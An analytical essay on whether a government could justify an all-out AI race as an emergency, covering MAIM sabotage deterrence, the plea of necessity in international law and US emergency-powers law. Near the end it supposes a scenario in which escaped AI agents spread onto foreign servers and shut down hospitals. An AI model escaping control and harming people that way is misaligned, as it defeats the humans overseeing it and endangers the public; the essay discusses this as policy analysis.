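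Nobody outside China's leadership seems to know exactly what the phrase "extraordinary measures" permits. Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) found its meaning unclear but expected a much more aggressive effort to replace foreign technology. That would be industrial policy on a huge scale, which doesn't need a supreme emergency to justify it. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the plan prioritizes using AI widely across the economy, rather than focusing only on the most advanced models.

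Xi himself has criticised other countries for treating AI as a security matter. In a July 2026 speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. That objection is awkward because his own doctrine applies the idea of security to almost everything. He also called for AI to remain under human control, and Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country".

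State media have also rejected the idea that one country can win. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) quotes experts who argue that a winner could not escape the risks of AI. If Chinese leaders believe this, they see the contest as closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

In November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning did not include a call to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Three days later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said the next day that they had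 agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds few details.

Some Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and that an American think tank cited his announcement as a reason not to pause.

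These public statements show no sign that Beijing is claiming a supreme emergency to justify dropping AI safety measures, but they are weak evidence about secret plans. Chinese courts and legislators also constrain the Party's leaders far less than American ones constrain a president, so Xi would have less need to declare an emergency before setting a rule aside.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

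A state that feared its rival's superintelligence might try to stop the rival's program instead of outrunning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang had placed the newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war two months earlier.

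*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be "a severe national security emergency" for any superpower. The rival could lose control of its AI, endangering everyone's survival, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The paper therefore predicts that a threatened state would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or, in extreme cases, a physical attack on data centres. Each superpower knows that the others could do this, so none can expect to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

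Hendrycks and colleagues accept that both rivals could face an emergency, but they see this as an argument against a race. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would give China a reason to attack the project. Its supporters assume that China would do nothing while the United States gained the power to dominate it, which the United States would never do if the positions were reversed.

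The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. In the Cold War, a state threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival finishes a project, so it has to know how far along the project is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that knowing this is harder than the theory's inventors admit.

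Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 20 large AI projects is heading for superintelligence. A state's spies recognise 90 per cent of these, but also raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. If it waited for certainty instead, it might act too late.

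Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues cite conflicting views on whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program. Two of the critics they cite, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, conclude that mutual sabotage probably won't work. The threat of sabotage will not deter a state that doubts its rival can stop its project. If more than two states were involved, misunderstandings would be more likely, because the victim of an attack might blame the wrong state.

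In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the theory. They think the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. For example, governments could agree in advance which projects are too dangerous to tolerate, so that ordinary AI development would not provoke an attack.

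This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would prevent sabotage. But it doesn't show that the threats would be stable, and a government with a declared policy of sabotage might use that policy against a commercial competitor. The theory is most useful as a warning to supporters of racing, who have to count a Chinese attack on the American program among the risks of their plan.

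### Would a state attack first?

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and a pre-emptive attack when the rival seems about to strike. Walzer accepts some pre-emptive attacks but rejects preventive wars to preserve a balance of power, because a rival's growing strength does not show that it intends to attack. An attack on a foreign AI laboratory would usually be preventive.

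Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents from the nuclear age. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the United States had the bomb. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program. These cases show that even thoughtful people can find preventive attack tempting, but neither led to an attack. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and the United States came to tolerate both arsenals. The cases are therefore better evidence that states consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out.

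Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes gone to war to prevent a rival's rise, but they give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

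Their doubts would weaken if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The crisis also shows that leaders have options between attacking and doing nothing, since President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted.

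Emergency language could make an attack more likely, because a rival could cite it as evidence of hostile intent. If American officials announced that superintelligence would let them dominate China, Chinese officials could quote them to argue that attacking the American program was self-defence.

A war might also begin in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. American controls already limit China's access to the best chips from Taiwan, so a war that shut down the island's factories might set back American AI more than Chinese AI. A Chinese government that thought it was about to lose the race would therefore have an extra reason to risk war, and the United States would have an extra reason to defend the island.

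## Could a state plead necessity in international law?

International law has its own form of emergency reasoning, the plea of necessity, in which a state argues that it broke an obligation because nothing else would have averted a grave and imminent peril. In March 1967, for example, the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. When other remedies failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first, and no other government protested.

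A government running an all-out AI race might defend itself in a similar way. It would then have to meet conditions set by others and might have to persuade judges it did not choose.

### Which obligation would an AI race break?

A state needs to plead necessity only if it has broken an obligation. The usual statement of the rules is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers who help the United Nations develop international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches an obligation that binds it at the time, so building AI quickly is not unlawful just because it is dangerous.

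No treaty yet limits how fast a country may develop AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but find that it does not specifically address human extinction. The convention also does not require members to apply it to activities that protect national security.

An AI race is more likely to break the older duty not to harm other countries. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in Albanian waters. The court has since held that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. Lawyers would have to extend these rules from mines and pollution to AI. The extension would be small if an AI system helped someone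 release a virus that spread abroad, but larger if people in other countries gradually lost control of their economies.

A state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government could therefore run a serious risk of disaster for years without breaching the duty, as long as the disaster didn't happen. Some related duties apply before any harm occurs. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ held that a state must assess an industrial project's environmental effects in advance if the project might cause significant harm across a border. If a similar duty applied to AI, a government that skipped safety tests might breach it even if no harm followed.

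The conduct must also count as the state's own. This is easy to show if a government laboratory builds the AI, because a state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when officials exceed their orders. Albader applies the same rule to autonomous weapons and argues that a state remains responsible if its weapon malfunctions and attacks civilians. A private company's conduct counts only in limited cases, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control.

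But a government that fails to regulate a dangerous company may breach its own duty to prevent harm. It could still dispute that its failure caused the damage. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), the harm must be something that would not have happened without the failure, and the connection must be direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible.

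Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life, which human rights treaties protect, obliges states to regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely it is to cause extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Their argument may help Americans more than people in other countries, because the US government has long held that the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, covers only people on its own territory. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

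Trade rules matter mainly when one country tries to slow another. In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against American restrictions on chip exports. But WTO rules contain their own security exception, which a state would normally use instead of pleading necessity.

A future AI treaty would create the clearest obligation, but it would probably let members withdraw lawfully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used a similar clause, with six months' notice, to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A state that could leave an AI treaty this way would need to plead necessity only for breaches it committed before the notice period ended.

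### What the state must show

The commission wrote Article 25, on necessity, in the negative to discourage abuse, of which Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 is the classic example. A state may not plead necessity unless it meets all of these conditions:

1. The act protects an essential interest. This need not be the state's existence, and could be its environment or the safety of its people.
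2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest. The state must establish the peril from the evidence reasonably available at the time, and a mere fear is not enough.
3. The act is the only way to protect the interest. The plea fails if the state has lawful alternatives, including cooperation with other countries, even if they are more expensive or less convenient.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
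5. The obligation does not rule out the plea. Some treaties on the conduct of war do so, because their drafters already had emergencies in mind.
6. The state has not contributed to the situation. Only a substantial contribution counts.

A state that pleads necessity has to prove its case. It cannot avoid this by changing its own law, because an act that is lawful at home may still be wrongful internationally. A US declaration of national emergency would therefore not be enough to establish necessity.

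Under Article 26, necessity never excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement. These norms include the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, torture and crimes against humanity. The legal plea is therefore narrower than Walzer's doctrine. Walzer would let a state in extreme danger bomb enemy civilians, but a widespread attack on civilians is a crime against humanity under modern law.

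Under Article 27, necessity does not cancel the obligation, so the state must comply again as soon as the peril ends, or comply in part if the peril has partly receded. It may also owe compensation for material losses, since otherwise it could protect itself at the expense of an innocent neighbour. A successful plea means that the act was not legally wrongful, whereas Walzer holds that it remains morally wrong.

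### How necessity differs from self-defence

Self-defence is a response to an armed attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises the right to it, and a state that stays within the limits of that right does not wrong the attacker. A state can plead necessity even when no one has done wrong. Liberia, whose flag the *Torrey Canyon* flew, had not attacked Britain. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defence for a state that breaks an obligation to a "less imperilled State".

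The distinction between self-defence and necessity was once less clear. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers often quote these words as a test of self-defence, but Britain was really pleading necessity, since the United States had not attacked it.

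If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre to sabotage a superintelligence project, it could not plead necessity, which does not excuse aggression. American officials would have to claim self-defence, even though China had not attacked. Some lawyers think a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to happen, but building a powerful AI system is not in itself an attack.

A cyber operation that disabled the data centre without physical damage would be a harder case. In *The plea of necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) call the plea an "oft overlooked" response to hostile cyber operations. Lahmann (2023) examines unresolved questions about the plea in *The plea of necessity in cyber emergencies*.

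If China broke an AI treaty, the United States could take countermeasures instead of pleading necessity. It would break an obligation to China in return, without using force, to make China comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and they excuse only breaches of obligations to the state that did wrong, so the United States could not rely on them to answer a complaint from Bolivia.

### Hungary's abandoned dams

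The leading case on necessity concerns a system of dams on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in a 1977 treaty to build for electricity, navigation and flood protection. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the Danube plain, creating a "state of ecological necessity". The International Court of Justice rejected this plea in 1997, though it confirmed that customary law allows pleas of necessity in exceptional cases.

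The judges readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but they did not think it had shown an imminent peril. Even serious uncertainty about the dams' effects could not establish one. In June 1989 a committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had written that reliable predictions would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. The judges accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but most of these dangers were distant and uncertain.

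Hungary also had other ways to protect itself. It could have put gravel into the river to replace what the current washed away, or purified river water for Budapest. These measures would have cost more than abandoning the dam, but that did not make abandoning it the only option. The two governments were also negotiating possible changes to the project.

Finally, Hungary had helped create its own difficulty. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked in 1983 to slow the work, agreed in February 1989 to speed it up, and then stopped three months later. The judges held that this would have defeated the plea even if the emergency had been real.

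The judges therefore did not need to decide whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. As a result, the case offers little guidance on the condition about harm to others, which may be the most important one for AI. Hungary accepted that even a successful plea would not free it from compensating its partner.

### Argentina's financial crisis

Judges can disagree about whether the same crisis justifies the plea. In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas industry and promised investors that companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars. It ended this arrangement in January 2002, after an economic collapse and violent protests that had brought down the president. The peso then lost most of its value. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, claimed compensation under a treaty between the United States and Argentina. Their cases went to separate tribunals,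 which had one arbitrator in common but reached opposite conclusions:

| Question | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Was the crisis severe enough? | No, it fell short of total collapse | Yes |
| Were the measures the only way? | No | Yes, a broad response was necessary |
| Had Argentina contributed? | Yes, substantially | The investors had not proved it |
| Did Argentina owe compensation for losses during the crisis? | Yes | No |

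The LG&E arbitrators relied mainly on a clause in the investment treaty that permits measures needed for public order or essential security, and used Article 25 to support their conclusion. They dated the emergency from 1 December 2001, when Argentina restricted bank withdrawals, to 26 April 2003, around the time of a presidential election. They held that Argentina owed nothing for losses in those 17 months, but should have restored the investors' rights or compensated them once the emergency ended.

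Other tribunals rejected Argentina's plea in cases brought by the energy companies Enron and Sempra, but review committees annulled those findings in 2010. The Enron committee faulted the arbitrators for not settling what "only way" means, including whether a measure that is less likely to work counts as an alternative. The answer matters to supporters of an AI race, who could admit that safer policies exist but argue that those policies would probably fail.

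### The survival of a state

The International Court of Justice came closest to the idea of supreme emergency in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war. They split seven to seven on a further statement, which passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. It said that using these weapons would generally be unlawful, but that the court could not decide whether it would be unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

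The seven judges who voted against this statement did so for conflicting reasons. Gilbert Guillaume thought the court should have said openly that a state may use nuclear weapons as its last means of survival. He thought states are free to act where the law gives no answer. Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought any use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. Shigeru Oda thought the court should not have given an opinion at all.

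Supporters of an AI race could cite Guillaume, but the court's opinion gives them little help. It concerns self-defence, which requires an armed attack, and advisory opinions do not bind states. Bedjaoui also denied that the court had left room to treat nuclear weapons as lawful. He thought it would be "very rash" to put, without hesitation, a state's survival above humanity's. A government would be making that choice if it risked losing control of superintelligence to preserve its independence.

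The judges also rejected the argument that humanitarian law does not apply to nuclear weapons because it predates them. Governments would probably have just as much trouble arguing that AI is too new for existing law to apply.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency?

In the Danube case, the ICJ held that a state is not the sole judge of its own plea of necessity. Governments have resisted this idea most strongly in trade disputes about national security.

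From January 2016, Russia prevented Ukraine from sending goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail directly across the Russian border. Ukraine complained to the WTO, and Russia relied on an exception for action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The WTO panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), records Russia's argument that the panel had no power to examine the matter once Russia had invoked the exception.

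The law firm Mayer Brown, in *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019), describes this as the first case in which a WTO panel ruled on that argument. The panel rejected it, but found that Russia had acted in an emergency. The panel treated the existence of an emergency as a fact it could check, and armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine had created an obvious one. Russia had much more freedom to choose its response, though it had to act in good faith and show that the response was plausibly connected to the emergency. The panel also held that ordinary political or economic disputes are not emergencies.

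The exception could still give governments wide latitude. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, said that the United States also faced an emergency in international relations, but admitted that this might be a minority view. WTO panels disagreed in December 2022, when they ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The US government responded that it would not let the WTO decide what its security required.

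A court might never rule on an AI program. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state could usually sue them there only if they consented or a particular treaty allowed it. Other governments would still have to decide whether to accept a plea of necessity, and if they rejected it, they could respond with protests, sanctions or countermeasures.

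### Would an AI program meet the conditions?

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that requires international inspectors to test every advanced model before release. A hostile state outside the treaty seems to be weeks away from superintelligence. American officials release their own model without the tests, hoping it can design defences in time. A Bolivian official objects that this breaks the treaty and puts Bolivians in danger.

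The United States could easily show an essential interest, since its independence would qualify. This is an easier test than Walzer's test of gravity.

A state would find it much harder to show that the peril was imminent. Officials could argue that once a rival's AI begins to improve itself rapidly, domination becomes inevitable, even if it is still a year away. This fits what the ICJ said about distant dangers, but the state would have to show that the rapid improvement had begun and would continue. If its own experts said that they needed more data, the plea would fail for the same reason as Hungary's. A state that refuses to show secret evidence to a judge may also be unable to prove its case. A plea about China in late 2026 would almost certainly fail, since there is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence.

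The officials would also have to show that skipping the tests was the only way to avert the peril. As under Walzer's requirement of last resort, they would fail if they could have paid to finish the tests in time. They would have a better case if even the fastest possible test would take a month and the rival needed only two weeks.

The United States would have contributed to the peril if, for example, it had earlier promised to dominate the world with AI and its rival had started racing in response. A contribution doesn't have to be unlawful, since Hungary broke no rule by asking to change the construction schedule. But arbitrators who followed the LG&E award might require Bolivia to prove that the United States had contributed, which would be difficult if the rival's reasons for racing were secret.

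If two rivals provoked each other into racing, both would have contributed to the danger. Walzer's doctrine might permit each to claim an emergency, but possibly neither could plead necessity under Article 25.

The officials would probably find the condition about harm to others hardest to meet. If the untested model had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, releasing it would cause about 410 million deaths on average. That is more than the population of the United States, so the expected deaths would outweigh the lives saved even if the release were certain to save every American. The condition does not require judges to count deaths in this way, but they would have to weigh the interests of everyone the model endangered.

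A supporter of racing could reply that a risk is not yet an impairment, so a model that has harmed nobody has not impaired anyone's interests. The wording of the articles gives this reply some support. Article 24, on distress, covers cases such as a pilot who enters foreign airspace to save the passengers, and it excludes acts likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". Article 25 has no such clause. Still, it would be strange to let a government take a risk with other people's lives that a pilot may not take under Article 24.

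A better reply is that the release would protect the whole world, because the rival's AI was even more likely to escape control. A state can plead necessity to protect the interests of the international community as well as its own. If the officials could prove their claim, the condition about harm to others might support their plea instead of defeating it. But they would need good evidence about the safety of both systems, which is hard to get without testing their own.

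Even if the plea succeeded, the United States would have to let the inspectors in as soon as the peril ended. It might also owe Bolivia compensation if the model damaged hospitals or power stations there. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, which is another reason for judges to be strict before accepting the plea.

Necessity is better suited to stopping a dangerous AI system than to racing to build one. Suppose American AI agents escape onto servers in Chile and start shutting down hospitals in Bolivia. Chile cannot act in time, so Bolivian officials disable the servers remotely without its permission. Even if this violated Chile's sovereignty, Bolivia would have a strong plea, because it did not cause the danger, the attack has already begun, and the harm to Chile is small. Bolivia might still have to pay for any damaged equipment. The United States would have a weaker plea if it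 disabled the same servers, because it might have helped create the emergency by failing to contain the agents.

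## When would an AI emergency end?

The United States has been in a national emergency partly about AI since 9 August 2023, and nobody has said what would end it. President Biden declared the emergency, which unlocked special presidential powers, in Executive Order 14105. He cited the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, and used the powers to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. This is the nearest thing the country has to a declared AI emergency, though restricting investment is far milder than an all-out race, and the order doesn't let anyone skip safety tests.

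In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2024), Biden gave his reasons for renewing the national emergency declared in 2023. Trump repeated them almost word for word in the Federal Register in 2025 and again on 3 August 2026. In the 2026 notice, he cites the "comprehensive, long-term strategies" of countries of concern, but does not name China or AI or say whether the danger has grown or shrunk since 2023. Those countries will presumably still have long-term strategies next August, so the same reasons could support another renewal.

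Congress passed a law in December 2025 that lets the Treasury restrict such investments. Once the Treasury has written rules under it, a president could end the emergency and keep the restrictions.

### How the National Emergencies Act works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because earlier emergencies had continued after their causes had passed. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying the only emergency known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found that four were in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the 1976 law, as codified in the U.S. Code, most of the powers officials held under these old emergencies ended after two years.

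The president must publicly declare a new emergency and specify which powers he is using. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending it.

Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could at first end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions, as POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* recounts.

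Congress has also neglected its six-monthly reviews. A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review meeting in the next quarter-century. By February 2025 members had submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one had become law. That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before Biden had planned to end it.

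The law professor Elena Chachko counts 54 active emergencies, up from 30 in 2013 (*Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, Notice & Comment). Trump declared another in August 2026, over foreign equipment in the power grid (Willrich 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*). The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American embassy staff hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little 2025). In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of September 2001, its 25th annual renewal in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

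Most of these emergencies are less alarming than their number suggests. Presidents use them mainly to impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, and Congress has often told them to do so (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). An IEEPA emergency often lasts nearly a decade. Such long emergencies may be a sensible way to run sanctions, but they are far from what the law's drafters expected. A House report from the time, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief".

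### What the courts will check

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. The justices found that the act's wording, which lets a president "regulate" imports, does not include a power to tax them.

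They did not strike down the emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on 24 March, about a month after he lost the case. American judges have generally been more willing to ask whether a statute allows a particular act than whether an emergency exists or is over. In 1948 the Supreme Court let the government deport a German under a wartime law three years after the fighting stopped, because the war had not formally ended.

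A president who cited IEEPA to set aside a statutory safety test would have a weak case, because the act concerns transactions in which foreigners have an interest. But other laws set fewer conditions. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, writes that an emergency declaration opens up nearly 100 statutory provisions with no meaningful conditions of their own. One of them removes limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry. A president could use it to fund an AI program, and a court would have little basis for deciding that the need had passed.

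### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

American officials had unusually good evidence that the original reason for the Manhattan Project had lapsed. In late 1943 the army set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for the German bomb program. In November 1944 the team found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that the Germans were still doing small experiments and had not achieved a chain reaction. The following April the team found Germany's last experimental reactor, which was too small to work, in a cave at Haigerloch.

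Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that it was wonderful Germany had no bomb, because the United States would not have to use its own. The officer answered that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late in 1944 the head of his team, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and set off on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file wrongly accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

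In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why the others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He also remembered Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is one man's memory of a conversation 41 years earlier, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the beginning.

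In September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The money already spent was also a reason to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and that they would face relentless criticism if it failed. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later said that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered.

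There were reasons besides inertia to continue the project. Germany kept fighting until May 1945, papers from one city might have been incomplete, and the war with Japan was killing people every day. But the war with Japan was not the reason that had persuaded the refugee scientists, and Walzer does not think it created a supreme emergency. Because the laboratories, staff and budget were already in place, nobody had to argue for the project again from the beginning.

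An AI program that began out of fear of China could acquire new purposes. Its managers might come to value it for beating a different rival, or for the jobs and share prices that depended on it. Officials could make this harder by recording which danger led them to waive each safeguard. They would then need to make a new decision to keep the waiver for a different reason.

### Who should be able to end an emergency?

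The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that democracies sometimes need to concentrate power to survive. His model was the Roman Republic, which could appoint a dictator for up to six months in a crisis. Rossiter wanted modern emergency governments to follow strict rules. Whoever receives emergency powers should not decide when they begin or end, and nobody should grant them without arranging in advance for them to end.

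The National Emergencies Act breaks the first of these rules, because the president declares the emergency, uses the powers and decides each year whether to keep them. The yearly deadline is supposed to restrain the president by ending the emergency, but the president can postpone it with a one-page notice.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer writing after the attacks of September 2001, proposed making an emergency harder to continue the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would need 60 per cent of legislators for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent from then on. Under his proposal, 21 US senators could end an emergency that had lasted about seven months. At present, ending an emergency that the president wants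 to keep takes 67 senators and two-thirds of the House.

Ackerman designed his proposal for terrorist attacks, and a program that takes years to build would be hard to run on two-month extensions. A rival might also decide to wait until 21 senators were ready to block an extension. These objections are weaker if the rising majorities apply only to waivers of safety rules. Congress could then fund AI research for five years in the ordinary way, while each vote to keep a dangerous-capability test suspended would need a larger majority than the last.

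The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in 2003 that the law should stay as it is, and that when the danger is great enough, officials should break it openly, admit doing so, and let the public judge them afterwards. A legislature could approve what they did or protect them from lawsuits, voters could remove them, and a jury could convict them. This resembles Walzer's view that leaders must accept responsibility for the wrong they do, and American presidents once worked in roughly this way. In April and May 1861, with Congress out of session and the South in revolt, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. In a message to Congress that July, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019), he defended the measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted members to ratify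 them, and they approved the larger army.

Lincoln's example depends on conditions that an AI race may not meet. His blockade was public, and Congress reviewed his actions within three months. If officials secretly released an untested system, the public might not learn of it for years, and if the system escaped human control, there might be no one left to judge the officials.

Some theorists doubt that any of these rules would hold. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception". He thought no law could specify in advance what an emergency would be or what it would require, so somebody had to decide without a law to follow. Schmitt meant this partly as a defence of strong executive power, but his critics take it as a warning that whoever decides whether an emergency exists can also refuse to admit that it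 is over. In February 1933, after a fire at the German parliament, Hitler's government suspended basic rights by an emergency decree that stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben went further, arguing in *State of Exception* that governments, including democratic ones, had made emergency rule a normal way of governing. The 54 American emergencies support his claim, but the Covid emergency shows that emergencies can end. Congress voted to end it and Biden signed the resolution, partly because the danger had visibly receded and voters were tired of the restrictions. Voters may not tire of an AI race in the same way, because skipped tests don't inconvenience them.

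Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit or invent crises. A competition between great powers would suit such a leader because it can last for decades and much of the evidence about it is secret.

### Five possible end points for a race

Hegseth told the Pentagon that the military AI race would last "for the foreseeable future". Supporters of an emergency program could be more specific and promise to stop racing when the United States reaches superintelligence, when its lead is long enough, when China signs a treaty that inspectors can verify, on a set date, or when evidence shows that China is not racing. An end point is useful only if people outside the program can tell when it arrives, someone has the authority to announce it, and the country in the lead would be willing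 to stop.

| End point | Can outsiders observe it? | Who would declare it? | Would the leader want to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to superintelligence | Poorly | The developer or its government | Probably not, with a rival close behind |
| A fixed lead | Partly | Government testers | Probably not, since the lead would shrink |
| A verified treaty | Yes, if inspections work | Both governments | Yes, if it fears losing control |
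| A date | Yes | Nobody, unless legislators extend it | Legislators might, the president probably not |
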